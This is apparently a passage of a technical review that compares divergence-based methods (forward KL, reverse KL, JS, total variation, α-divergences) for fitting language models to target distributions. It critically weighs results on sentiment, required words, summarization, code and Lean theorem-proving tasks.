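Eight of the thirteen tasks require a single word, so the study covers a narrower range than thirteen distinct tasks would. Reverse KL is infinite for the six filtered targets, so all four divergences can be compared on only seven tasks.

### Positive sentiment

The sentiment target weights each text by its classifier score raised to the tenth power. The reverse-KL run is ordinary KL-penalized training. It reached the highest average sentiment score and by far the lowest reverse KL, but it did not lower the other three divergences. The other runs lowered all four, and the JS run did best overall.

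Go and colleagues also measured the variety and fluency of the texts. The table gives their averages, with what are presumably standard deviations:

| Trained on | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 159.1 ± 9.6 | 0.62 ± 0.01 | 58.9 ± 7.5 |
| Total variation | 157.6 ± 8.9 | 0.65 ± 0.01 | 59.5 ± 5.3 |
| JS | 158.0 ± 8.6 | 0.64 ± 0.01 | 59.7 ± 6.2 |
| Reverse KL | 151.0 ± 8.0 | 0.70 ± 0.01 | 53.2 ± 4.1 |

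The entropies must be for whole texts, because the entropy of a single token from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 is at most 10.8 nats. The gap of 7 to 8 nats is no larger than the spread, so on its own it is weak evidence that reverse KL reduced variety. The Self-BLEU scores are stronger evidence because their gap is several times the spread. The reverse-KL texts were more similar to one another and more fluent. Go and colleagues conclude that the reverse-KL policy captured only part of the target.

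The pseudo-rewards help explain the result. Suppose two texts have the same probability under the base model and under the policy, and the classifier scores one at 1.00 and the other at 0.06. Under reverse KL, the second text's pseudo-reward is 28 lower. The JS pseudo-reward levels off at −0.69, so JS penalizes the second text only slightly more than one that the policy produces a few times too often.

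The six sample texts that the paper prints for each method suggest that part of the JS policy's extra variety consists of texts that the target almost excludes, a drawback that the diversity scores don't show. All six from the reverse-KL policy score 1.00, while three of the six from the JS policy score 0.06 or less. Relative to the base model, the target weights a text that scores 1.00 more than a trillion times as heavily as one that scores 0.06. Six samples are too few to estimate how common such low-scoring texts are.

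### Required words

The four words were "amazing", "restaurant", "amusing" and "Wikileaks", which appear in between 1,000 and 8 of every million GPT-2 texts. Every divergence moved the policy toward the target by all the measures available. Forward KL did worst, and the other runs beat it even when Go and colleagues measured the result in forward KL. These are the averages over the words:

| Trained on | Share of texts with the word | Self-BLEU | Perplexity |
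|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.45 ± 0.09 | 0.66 ± 0.02 | 90.6 ± 11.7 |
| Total variation | 0.60 ± 0.12 | 0.67 ± 0.01 | 80.5 ± 8.8 |
| JS | 0.66 ± 0.14 | 0.67 ± 0.01 | 79.5 ± 8.8 |
| Reverse KL | 0.60 ± 0.20 | 0.66 ± 0.02 | 79.5 ± 7.8 |

JS's lead over total variation and reverse KL is small compared with the spread. The spread probably includes differences between words, in which case it overstates the uncertainty about which method is better on any one word. Even so, the averages alone don't establish that JS is better than total variation. The evidence that forward KL is worst is stronger, because forward KL also has the highest perplexity and the largest divergences from the target.

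The trade-off between success and variety seen in the sentiment task did not appear here. Reverse KL again tended to give lower entropy, but Self-BLEU was practically the same for all four methods, and Go and colleagues found no significant difference in text diversity.

The success rates are also hard to interpret for the tilted targets because the right frequency for each word depends on β, which the paper doesn't state separately for these runs. If β was 0.1, as in the sentiment task, a policy that matched the target exactly would use "amazing" in 96% of its texts but "Wikileaks" in only 15%, and would average 65% over the four words. The measured divergences are therefore better evidence for JS than its success rate of 0.66.

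### Proportions, summaries and code

The goal of the gender task was to generate biographies that always contain at least one word from a list of science words, with female pronouns outnumbering male ones in half of them. Forward KL, which Khalifa and colleagues had used for such targets, again did worst. Reverse KL did best, and came closer than the others to putting a science word in every text. The resulting model had lower entropy, so some of the gain may have come from producing less varied text. This task is the clearest exception to the claim that JS is the best choice.

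The other distributional task concerned regard, a classifier's score for how favorably a text portrays a group of people. GPT-2's continuations of prompts about Muslims scored 0.385 on average, compared with 0.568 for Christians, and the target distribution raised the average for Muslims to match. Averaged over the methods, training increased the ratio of the two scores from 0.677 to 0.801, which closes a little under 40% of the gap. Total variation did poorly because its updates stay noisy when the base model is already close to the target, as it was here.

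In the summarization task, JS came closer to the target than forward KL, which Korbak and colleagues had used earlier for the same task. Training also increased the summaries' word overlap with human-written ones (measured by the ROUGE score), although it never used the human summaries.

The printed examples include a false statement that the check on names can't catch. One article covers the upcoming boxing match between Floyd Mayweather and Manny Pacquiao. A summary from the total-variation policy passes the check even though it describes Mayweather as "fighting for Manny Pacquiao in a series".

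In the code task, GPT-Neo continued Python function signatures taken from GitHub, and a sample passed if the Python interpreter raised no exception. Training increased the share of valid functions and reduced violations of PEP 8, Python's style guide. JS again fit the target better than forward KL.

### Why another divergence can lower forward KL

With a few exceptions, such as reverse KL in the sentiment task, Go and colleagues found that one or a few methods did best by every measure, including divergences that those methods did not minimize. For example, training on JS often gave a lower forward KL than training on forward KL itself.

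This is possible because the divergence determines only the average update. Each actual update is estimated from a limited batch of texts, and a noisy estimate can make less progress than a steadier one that points in a slightly worse direction. Go and colleagues propose this explanation because forward KL gives very large pseudo-rewards to texts that the policy produces far too rarely.

The plots show a much larger standard deviation of pseudo-rewards for forward KL. This alone proves little, because the scale of the pseudo-rewards differs between divergences, so the noise has to be compared with the size of the average update.

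The four-text example allows this comparison. Take the filtered target (0, 0, 0.75, 0.25), the policy (0.2, 0.1, 0.69, 0.01) and the idealized softmax with one parameter per text. Dividing the variance of a single-sample update by the squared length of the average update gives the batch size at which noise and signal are equally large:

| Divergence | Samples needed for noise to equal signal |
|---|---|
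| Forward KL | 80 |
| JS | 6 |
| Total variation | 2 |

The JS update is steadier than the forward KL update, but on average it raises the probability of text 4, which the policy produces far too rarely, by much less. JS can still give better results with small batches. With very large batches, training with forward KL should reach a lower forward KL than training with JS.

The experiments with larger batches only partly support this explanation. Increasing the batch size helped forward KL, as the explanation predicts, but it still trailed at 2,048 texts per batch. Either 2,048 is too few, or noise is only part of the cause.

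Go and colleagues chose the hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, to suit forward KL and then used them for every method. This favored forward KL, so unequal tuning is not a good explanation for its poor results. The order of the other three is less certain, because each might have improved with its own settings.

### A target that GPT-2 could match

Misspecification is another possible reason for the poor results of forward KL. To test this, Go and colleagues used the original GPT-2 as the target and started the policy from a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on IMDB film reviews. Both have the same architecture, so the policy could match the target exactly by recovering the original parameters.

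In averages over three runs per method, training with reverse KL, total variation or JS made quick and steady progress. Training with forward KL slowly reduced the model's forward KL, reverse KL and JS divergences from the target, but increased its total variation distance. The pseudo-rewards for forward KL again varied widely. Misspecification therefore can't fully explain why forward KL lags, and the variance explanation becomes more plausible.

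Under forward KL, even a 40-token text can get a very large pseudo-reward. If each token is 1.5 times as likely under the target as under the policy, the text's pseudo-reward is about 11 million under forward KL and 15.5 under JS.

The test still doesn't show that noise was the cause, but a small additional experiment could. Ordinary supervised training on samples from the original GPT-2 minimizes forward KL without importance weights. If a policy trained this way matched the JS policy, the cause would be the noisy estimate, whereas if it also did worse, the cause would be forward KL itself.

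The same runs give some evidence that the training can restore abilities it doesn't target. Fine-tuning on film reviews had damaged GPT-2's ability to summarize a news article when given the cue "TL;DR:". Fitting the original distribution on texts of at most 40 tokens largely restored this ability, although the training used no news articles or summaries.

With reverse KL, entropy dropped early but recovered in this experiment, where the target was reachable. In the sentiment task, where the target may not have been reachable, variety stayed low. This fits the view that mode-seeking does lasting harm only under misspecification, but the two targets also differ in other ways. For example, the sentiment target, unlike the original GPT-2, gives almost no probability to many ordinary texts.

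### Larger models and the alignment–diversity frontier

Go and colleagues repeated the sentiment task with larger versions of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. The average sentiment score rose steadily with model size under every divergence, and the ranking of the methods stayed about the same. They take this trend as a sign that their findings will carry over to even larger models.

I think the evidence for that is thin. It covers one task and a thirteenfold increase in model size. The scaling plots show the sentiment score and the entropy, which don't measure how well each policy fits its target. None of the GPT-2 models had instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. A developer today would usually start from a much larger instruction-tuned model that writes far longer texts. Forward KL would suffer if longer texts made extreme probability ratios more common,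 as they should, but it would benefit if the stronger base model already satisfied the requirement often, as it may.

The main evidence that JS is the best compromise is a plot of alignment against diversity for four groups of tasks: sentiment, required words with each of the two kinds of target, and gender balance. Alignment means how well the texts meet the stated requirement, and entropy measures diversity. Reverse KL tended toward high alignment and low diversity, and forward KL toward the opposite. JS was on the frontier in all four groups, meaning that no other method did better on one measure without doing worse on the other.

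Being on the frontier is a fairly weak test with only four methods. The methods with the highest alignment and the highest diversity are always on it, so being there doesn't show that a method balances the two. High entropy can also come from texts that the target excludes, as in the JS samples for sentiment. JS usually had low divergences from the target and rarely did badly, which is a more useful result.

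Go and colleagues therefore call JS "a reasonable default choice", but say that no divergence is best for every target. In an earlier workshop abstract, *Aligning Foundation Models for Language with Preferences Through f-Divergence Minimization* (2023), they concluded that different divergences suit different targets and did not single out JS.

### Later tests on newer models

No published study seems to have repeated the thirteen tasks on a larger model. In the closest follow-up, Kruszewski and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter theorem prover, but compared α-divergences and did not include JS. Other work tests parts of the 2023 findings in related settings.

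*MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026), the most informative study, comes from Meta and trained Qwen3-4B, an instruction-tuned model with 4 billion parameters, to spread its answers over five categories in given proportions. For each prompt, the program samples a group of answers, counts how often each category appears, and rewards the categories that appear too rarely. The rewards for forward KL, reverse KL and JS are the f-DPG pseudo-rewards, up to a constant and a scale factor, with category frequencies in place of text probabilities. The study also tested squared error.

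In the simplest task, every listed answer was correct (one prompt asked for any of the five oceans), so only the proportions mattered. One target was uniform. The other, a peaked target, excluded two of the five answers and split the probability evenly among the rest. The table shows the JS divergence from the target on new topics, and the share of answers that were not on the list at all:

| Trained on | Uniform: distance | Uniform: off the list | Peaked: distance | Peaked: off the list |
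|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.047 | 1.9% | 0.147 | 3.1% |
| Reverse KL | 0.050 | 1.4% | 0.185 | 4.0% |
| JS | 0.072 | 0.6% | 0.191 | 1.0% |
| Squared error | 0.090 | 0.7% | 0.200 | 0.8% |

Training on forward KL gave a lower JS divergence than training on JS did, which reverses the surprising result from 2023. Forward KL was also best by each of the other three measures, including in a harder version of the task where the prompt didn't list the answers.

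The reversal fits the variance explanation. Each group had 32 answers, so any category that appeared had a measured frequency of at least 1/32, and the ratio of target to measured frequency could not exceed 6.4 for the uniform target or 10.7 for the peaked one. Without extreme ratios, forward KL loses its main disadvantage. Kulkarni and colleagues did find that JS was the best compromise between matching the proportions and avoiding answers off the list, which gives the 2023 claim some support, though on a different trade-off.

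Later experiments combined the target proportions with a reward for correct answers. The model had to solve mathematics problems in five natural languages, or programming problems in five programming languages. Reverse KL had the lowest median distance from the target in five of six comparisons, including all three with the peaked target, which excluded the languages the model preferred. The choice among the three f-divergences affected the fit much more than the accuracy. On the uniform mathematics targets, the differences were too small to rank the methods, and the weight of the correctness reward mattered about as much as the divergence.

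Kulkarni and colleagues leave open why the ranking changes. The reason may be how strongly each method penalizes an excluded category. With 90% of the weight on correctness, the JS penalty for an excluded language is at most 0.035, so an accuracy gain of about 4 percentage points is enough to offset it. The forward-KL penalty is about three times as large, the reverse-KL penalty can be much larger still, and the squared-error penalty vanishes as the language becomes rare. In the programming task with this weighting and the peaked target, stronger penalties go with smaller distances: 0.010 for reverse KL, 0.029 for forward KL, 0.045 for JS and 0.218 for squared error. This advantage of reverse KL may not carry over to f-DPG, where the whole reward is part of the target and no separate reward competes with the divergence.

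*Teaching the Way, Not the Answer* (2026) used distillation to train a student model to match a teacher's next-token probabilities. Reverse KL had large early gradients and its reward soon deteriorated, while forward KL was steadier but improved less. The final method used JS, which agrees with the 2023 result, though for a different reason. In distillation, the program can compare the two models' probabilities for every possible next token directly, so forward KL needs no importance weights. Its steadiness here suggests that the noise in f-DPG comes from estimating forward KL with the policy's own samples.

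Another way to avoid large weights is to replace forward KL. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted forward KL's mass-covering behavior but used squared error, because the forward-KL weight can grow without limit as the policy's probability approaches zero. They compared probabilities within each group of sampled answers and added the squared-error loss to GRPO. On a benchmark of hard optimization problems, average solution quality rose from 40.1% to 43.9%. This shows an advantage over GRPO, but not over forward KL. In the study by Kulkarni and colleagues, squared error usually fit worst, partly because its correction for a rare category stays small.

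*f-PO* tested several divergences for fitting a tilted target to stored human preferences, on models of up to 8 billion parameters. An α-divergence gave the most competitive results, ahead of JS. Llama 3 8B Instruct trained with it won up to 45.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of answer quality, after a correction for answer length. However, the experiments measured only the quality of the answers, not their variety, and used no fresh samples from the policy.

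Studies that penalize a model for moving away from its base model disagree about which direction of KL works better. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that models trained with a reverse-KL penalty could still solve only about 85% of the out-of-domain problems they had solved before, and that forward KL and JS preserved more. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), a reverse-KL penalty worked better than a forward-KL penalty on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful. Both results are about penalties, so neither shows which divergence is best for fitting a model to a fixed target.

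## Experiments on theorem proving with verified answers

Go and colleagues measured variety by entropy and by overlap in wording. Variety has a practical use in theorem proving, where a program can check every proof, so a model that tries many approaches needs only one to work. Kruszewski and colleagues used this setting to compare α-divergences on a larger model, and presented the results at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

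### Training a prover

The experiments started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean. The data were about 10,000 problems from the public collection Lean Workbook, selected as solvable, with 200 of them reserved for testing. At each of 200 training steps, the policy wrote four proofs for each of 128 problems, with at most 1,024 tokens per proof. Lean accepted or rejected each proof, and training used the filtered target for each problem. The experiments produced thirteen models this way, with α ranging from 0 to 0.999.

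They also trained seven models with reward-based methods. Four used a pass/fail reward without a KL penalty: GRPO (in a version that corrects a bias), ReMax, GPG and RLOO, which is REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline. The fifth used GRPO with a strong KL penalty, β = 0.1. The last two changed the reward to encourage variety. One gave extra credit to correct proofs to which the policy assigned low probability, and the other, pass@k training, rewarded the policy for solving a problem at least once in several attempts.

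### Pass@1 and pass@256

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability s on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − s)^k (*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, 2026). The score for a test set is the average over problems. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both pass@1 and pass@256, while a model that solves every problem half the time has the same pass@1 but a pass@256 of practically 100%.

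The true success rate s is unknown, so Kruszewski and colleagues sampled n = 256 proofs per problem, counted the c correct ones, and used the standard estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k proofs out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct proof. For k = 1 the estimate is c/n, so pass@1 is the average validity, which the paper calls precision. For k = 256 it is 1 if any proof is correct and 0 otherwise, so pass@256 is the share of problems that the model solved at least once, which the paper calls coverage.

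Pass@1 and pass@256 are sensitive to different changes in a problem's success rate. Raising the rate from 1% to 100% adds 99 points to the problem's pass@1 but only about 8 to its expected pass@256. Lowering it from 1% to 0.1% reduces pass@1 by less than one point and expected pass@256 by about 70 points.

### The scores

| Model | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) | Problems solved, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
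| Base model | 55.3 | 86.5 | 173 |
| Pass@k training | 55.9 | 87.5 | 175 |
| GRPO, strong KL penalty | 60.7 | 87.0 | 174 |
| GRPO, credit for unlikely proofs | 67.7 | 86.0 | 172 |
| ReMax | 69.5 | 84.5 | 169 |
| GRPO | 70.0 | 81.0 | 162 |
| RLOO | 70.5 | 81.5 | 163 |
| GPG | 71.8 | 81.0 | 162 |
| α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 | 176 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 | 177 |
| α = 0.5 | 62.8 | 86.5 | 173 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 | 172 |
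| α = 0.96 | 69.6 | 86.0 | 172 |
| α = 0.97 | 70.3 | 81.5 | 163 |
| α = 0.997 | 72.2 | 83.5 | 167 |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 163 |

No setting achieves both the highest precision and the highest coverage. The model with α = 0.25 solved ten more problems than the one with α = 0.997, but its single attempts succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 72% for the other model. Most of the α-DPG models lie on or near the frontier between precision and coverage. GRPO does not, because the model with α = 0.997 scores 2.2 points higher on pass@1 and solves five more problems.

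The ranking also depends on the number of attempts. GRPO starts far ahead of the base model but falls behind it by 16 attempts. The model with α = 0.25 starts behind the GRPO variant that favors unlikely proofs but is ahead from four attempts on.

Each problem is worth half a percentage point, so small gaps in pass@256 mean little. Neighboring values of α give almost the same update, yet the model with α = 0.97 solved nine fewer problems than the one with α = 0.96, which suggests how much scores can vary between training runs. The claim that α-DPG has better coverage than every earlier method rests on a lead of two problems over pass@k training. That baseline also ran with half the learning rate and, with 32 proofs per problem, trained on only 16 problems per step, which may explain why its pass@1 hardly improved.

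The trend over all thirteen values of α is more convincing. The seven models with α up to 0.96 solved between 169 and 177 problems, and the six with α of 0.97 or higher solved between 163 and 167. Random variation in any one run can't explain why these ranges don't overlap.

All the models remain far from the target. On any problem that has a proof, every sample from the filtered target is a valid proof, so a policy that matched the target on the test problems would have a pass@1 of at least 88.5%. Part of the shortfall must come from imperfect generalization, since the policy never trained on these problems.

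Kruszewski and colleagues point out that low precision does little harm here, because Lean rejects the wrong proofs. If the verifier instead enforced rules about a model's behavior, weaker adherence could be more serious. They suggest that filtering again at generation time, as GUARD does, could help.

### Why α near 1 acts like REINFORCE

With α near 1, the pseudo-reward w^(1−α) − 1 is close to 0 for every valid proof and −1 for every invalid one, which amounts to a pass/fail reward. A group of four proofs shows the transition. Suppose two are valid, and w is nine times as high for one as for the other. When the program estimates Z from the same group, the values of w are 3.6, 0.4, 0 and 0. After subtracting the leave-one-out average, these are the numbers that multiply each proof's gradient:

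| | Underproduced valid proof | Overproduced valid proof | Each invalid proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | +3.47 | −0.80 | −1.33 |
| α = 0.5 | +1.69 | 0 | −0.84 |
| α = 0.9 | +0.83 | +0.53 | −0.68 |
| α = 0.999 | +0.668 | +0.665 | −0.667 |
| REINFORCE, pass/fail reward | +0.667 | +0.667 | −0.667 |

At α = 0, the update lowers the probability of a correct proof that the policy already produces too often. This protects variety, but part of the update moves probability between correct proofs instead of removing wrong ones. At α = 0.999, the update barely distinguishes the two correct proofs. In this respect it is close to REINFORCE, which Dymetman shows does not favor one valid answer over another.

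The calculation also explains why the experiments needed so many values of α close to 1. Most of the change from rewarding rare proofs to treating all correct proofs alike happens by α = 0.9, but pass@1 rose about as much between 0.9 and 0.997 as between 0 and 0.9.

RLOO is REINFORCE with the same baseline, batch size and learning rate as the α = 0.999 run, so it should produce nearly the same model. The two models solved the same number of problems but differed by 1.2 points in pass@1, perhaps because of chance or different number formats. The paper mentions float16, which reduces mismatches between the sampling and training software, only when describing the α-DPG runs. Gains of a point or two over the reward-based methods are therefore weak evidence that the choice of divergence helps.

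### Problems gained and lost

Kruszewski and colleagues sorted the test problems by how often each model solved them. A problem is easy if the model solves it in at least 80% of its attempts, medium if in 20% to 80%, hard if in less than 20%, and unsolved if none of its 256 attempts is a correct proof. For the base model, 64 problems were easy, 64 medium, 45 hard and 27 unsolved.

| | Medium problems that became easy | Newly solved | No longer solved |
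|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 25 | 7 | 4 |
| α = 0.25 | 26 | 7 | 3 |
| α = 0.5 | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| α = 0.9 | 42 | 4 | 5 |
| α = 0.997 | 54 | 6 | 12 |
| α = 0.999 | 53 | 6 | 16 |

Training with α = 0.999 made 24 of the 45 hard problems medium or easy, but the model stopped solving 14 others. With α = 0.25, only 14 became easier, but the model stopped solving only three.

The models differ in coverage mainly because some lose more problems than others. Across the thirteen values of α, they solved three to seven new problems and lost three to sixteen that the base model could solve. Low values of α therefore help more with retaining the base model's abilities than with finding new proofs. This is consistent with the filtered target, which contains only proofs that the base model can produce.

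Chance accounts for some of these changes. If a model solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average, it has a 37% chance of finding no proof in a given set of 256, so the problem could move between "hard" and "unsolved" without any change in the model.

A sign test gives a rough estimate of how often chance alone would produce differences this large. If two models were equally good, each problem that only one of them solved would be equally likely to favor either. A split at least as uneven as the 7 to 3 for α = 0.25 against the base model would then occur about a third of the time, and one at least as uneven as the 16 to 6 for the base model against α = 0.999 about 5% of the time.

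The difference between the two trained models is clearer. The model with α = 0.25 solved 14 more problems than the other. The counts imply that the other model solved at most nine problems that the α = 0.25 model missed. Even if it solved nine, and the α = 0.25 model solved 23 that the other missed, chance would produce such a gap only about 2% of the time. The evidence is a little weaker than this figure suggests, because α = 0.25 was the best of thirteen settings. The paper's own test is a paired bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the test problems. Neither test accounts for variation between training runs.

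The breakdown for GRPO shows 24 problems lost and three gained. That would leave 75.5% solved instead of the 81.0% in the paper's score table, so the breakdown probably comes from a separate evaluation. GRPO lost many hard problems in either case.

### Variety in the proofs

A Lean proof consists of tactics, which are commands that break a goal into simpler ones, and premises, which are theorems already available in Lean. To measure how evenly each model spread its choices, Kruszewski and colleagues computed the entropy over tactics and the entropy over premises in 256 proofs per problem.

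Premise entropy was 4.14 for the base model, 3.87 at α = 0.25, 3.47 at α = 0.9 and 2.54 at α = 0.999. These are the entropies of a uniform choice among about 63, 48, 32 and 13 premises, respectively. GRPO had an entropy of 2.60, close to the value at α = 0.999. Models with higher entropy generally had a higher pass@256 and a lower pass@1.

Entropy and coverage do not match perfectly. The base model used more varied premises than the model with α = 0.25 but solved four fewer problems, because variety helps only if enough attempts are correct. The entropy measurements also appear to include failed proofs, so a model that fails more often can score as more varied because it fails in many ways. Measuring entropy over correct proofs alone would better test whether a policy keeps the target's variety.

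In a smaller check, several models each generated 16 solutions to one problem. All the solutions were already likely under the base model, and the GRPO-trained model generated the same one 16 times. Kruszewski and colleagues take this to suggest that training reweights the base model's existing abilities rather than creating new ones. One problem is not enough to establish that, although the small number of newly solved problems also supports it.

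### Whether reverse KL caused the loss

The paper attributes the loss of variety in reward-based training to reverse KL. But GRPO, RLOO, GPG and ReMax ran without a KL penalty, so they were not minimizing a reverse KL to any target. Of the runs with an ordinary pass/fail reward, only the one with β = 0.1 had such a target, and it kept its coverage.

That run is close to a direct comparison of the two directions of KL. A β of 0.1 multiplies the odds of a valid proof by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Even where the base model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the tilted target is 96% valid, so on most problems it nearly equals the filtered target. The run scored 60.7/87.0, compared with 61.8/88.0 for α = 0. With almost the same target, reverse KL and forward KL gave almost the same result. (This assumes that the program computed the gradient of the penalty correctly, which some versions of GRPO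 may not do.)

Kruszewski and colleagues argue that as β falls, the reward term dominates the reverse-KL gradient and training turns into plain reward maximization. On this view, reverse KL does harm when a developer lowers β to gain precision. The experiment doesn't test that, because it includes no other KL-penalized runs with an ordinary pass/fail reward. A series of runs with β between 0.1 and 0.001 would show whether KL-penalized training can reach the same combinations of precision and coverage as α-DPG. The current results support fitting a target over maximizing reward alone more strongly than they support any particular divergence.

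The experiment also covers only one task and one base model, and it tests neither Jensen–Shannon divergence nor total variation. Because of clipping, the run labeled α = 0 did not minimize the exact forward KL. The paper acknowledges some of these limits.

### Raising α during training

The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the training path from the effect of the optimum. Kruszewski and colleagues proposed testing this by raising α gradually during training, but left the test for future work.

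On Lean, such a run should continue at the final α until pass@1 and entropy stop changing, which would remove the doubt about timing left by Fawkes and Hartford's molecule experiments. A run that lowers α instead would also be useful. A policy that has lost a proof rarely samples it, and training on the policy's own samples can't reward a proof that never appears. If variety did not return at a low α, the result would clearly depend on the path α took.

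### FlowRL and other explicit targets

*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) also replaces reward maximization with an explicit target, for ordinary mathematics and code. The target is proportional to the base model's probability times exp(15 · r̂), where r̂ is an answer's reward minus its group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A small network learns to predict the log of the normalizing constant, log Z, from the prompt. The experiment doesn't compare divergences, because it uses the squared-error loss from GFlowNets, which corresponds to reverse KL. Zhu and colleagues chose reverse KL because they could sample only from the policy, but DPG shows that forward KL can also be minimized with policy samples by using importance weights.

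They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics, and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on code. The mathematics scores are average accuracies over six benchmarks, with 16 answers per question:

| | Before training | GRPO | PPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 32B | 22.7 | 38.3 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| Mathematics, 7B | 23.0 | 32.5 | 32.0 | 35.6 |
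| LiveCodeBench, average accuracy | 30.7 | 32.8 | 35.1 | 37.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, pass@16 | 49.5 | 52.3 | 54.5 | 56.3 |

FlowRL's headline gains of 10 points over GRPO and 5 over PPO are for the 32B model; for the 7B model they are 3 to 4 points. FlowRL did worse than GRPO on the AMC 2023 competition problems at both sizes, by 10 points at 7B. Part of the 32B gain over GRPO reflects a weak baseline, since GRPO training lowered the model's score on the Minerva benchmark from 27.0 to 19.0.

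On AIME competition problems, GPT-4o-mini judged FlowRL's solutions to be almost twice as diverse as PPO's. The only coverage scores are for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, where FlowRL's lead over PPO was slightly smaller in pass@16 than in average accuracy. GRPO and PPO also raised pass@16 above the starting model's on these problems, so there was no loss of coverage for FlowRL to prevent.

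It is doubtful that matching the target produced these gains. To keep gradients stable on answers of up to 8,000 tokens, Zhu and colleagues divided the log-probabilities by the answer's length n, but not the reward. Their loss, apart from an importance weight, is

( log Z + (1/n) · log(π(y)/a(y)) − 15 · r̂(y) )²

For an answer of 1,000 tokens, this has about the same effect as a KL penalty with β = 1/15,000, or about 0.00007. The term that compares the policy with the base model is tiny next to the reward, so the update is close to GRPO's. The importance weights, which correct for samples from an older policy, mattered more. Without them, the 7B average fell from 35.6 to 26.7, well below GRPO's.

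*Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses human-written answers as part of the goal. Its objective is the pass rate multiplied by a measure of how closely features of the model's answers match those of human demonstrations. The demonstrations provide samples but no probabilities, so a second model, the discriminator, learns to tell the two sources apart. If the human distribution is ρ, an ideal discriminator gives the probability

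D = ρ/(ρ + π) = w/(1 + w), with w = ρ/π

and so recovers the same kind of ratio that f-DPG computes from a score function.

The paper lists two requirements for the measure of similarity. It must not be negative, or a higher pass rate could lower the objective, and the reward for each answer should have a limit, because unbounded rewards make the gradient noisy. Its choice corresponds to the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, a bounded f-divergence. Rewarding each answer by D itself has this property, because the average of D over the policy's samples is

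½ − ¼ · Σ (π − ρ)²/(π + ρ)

and the sum is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, up to a constant factor. The reward stays between 0 and 1 however rarely the policy produces a human-like answer.
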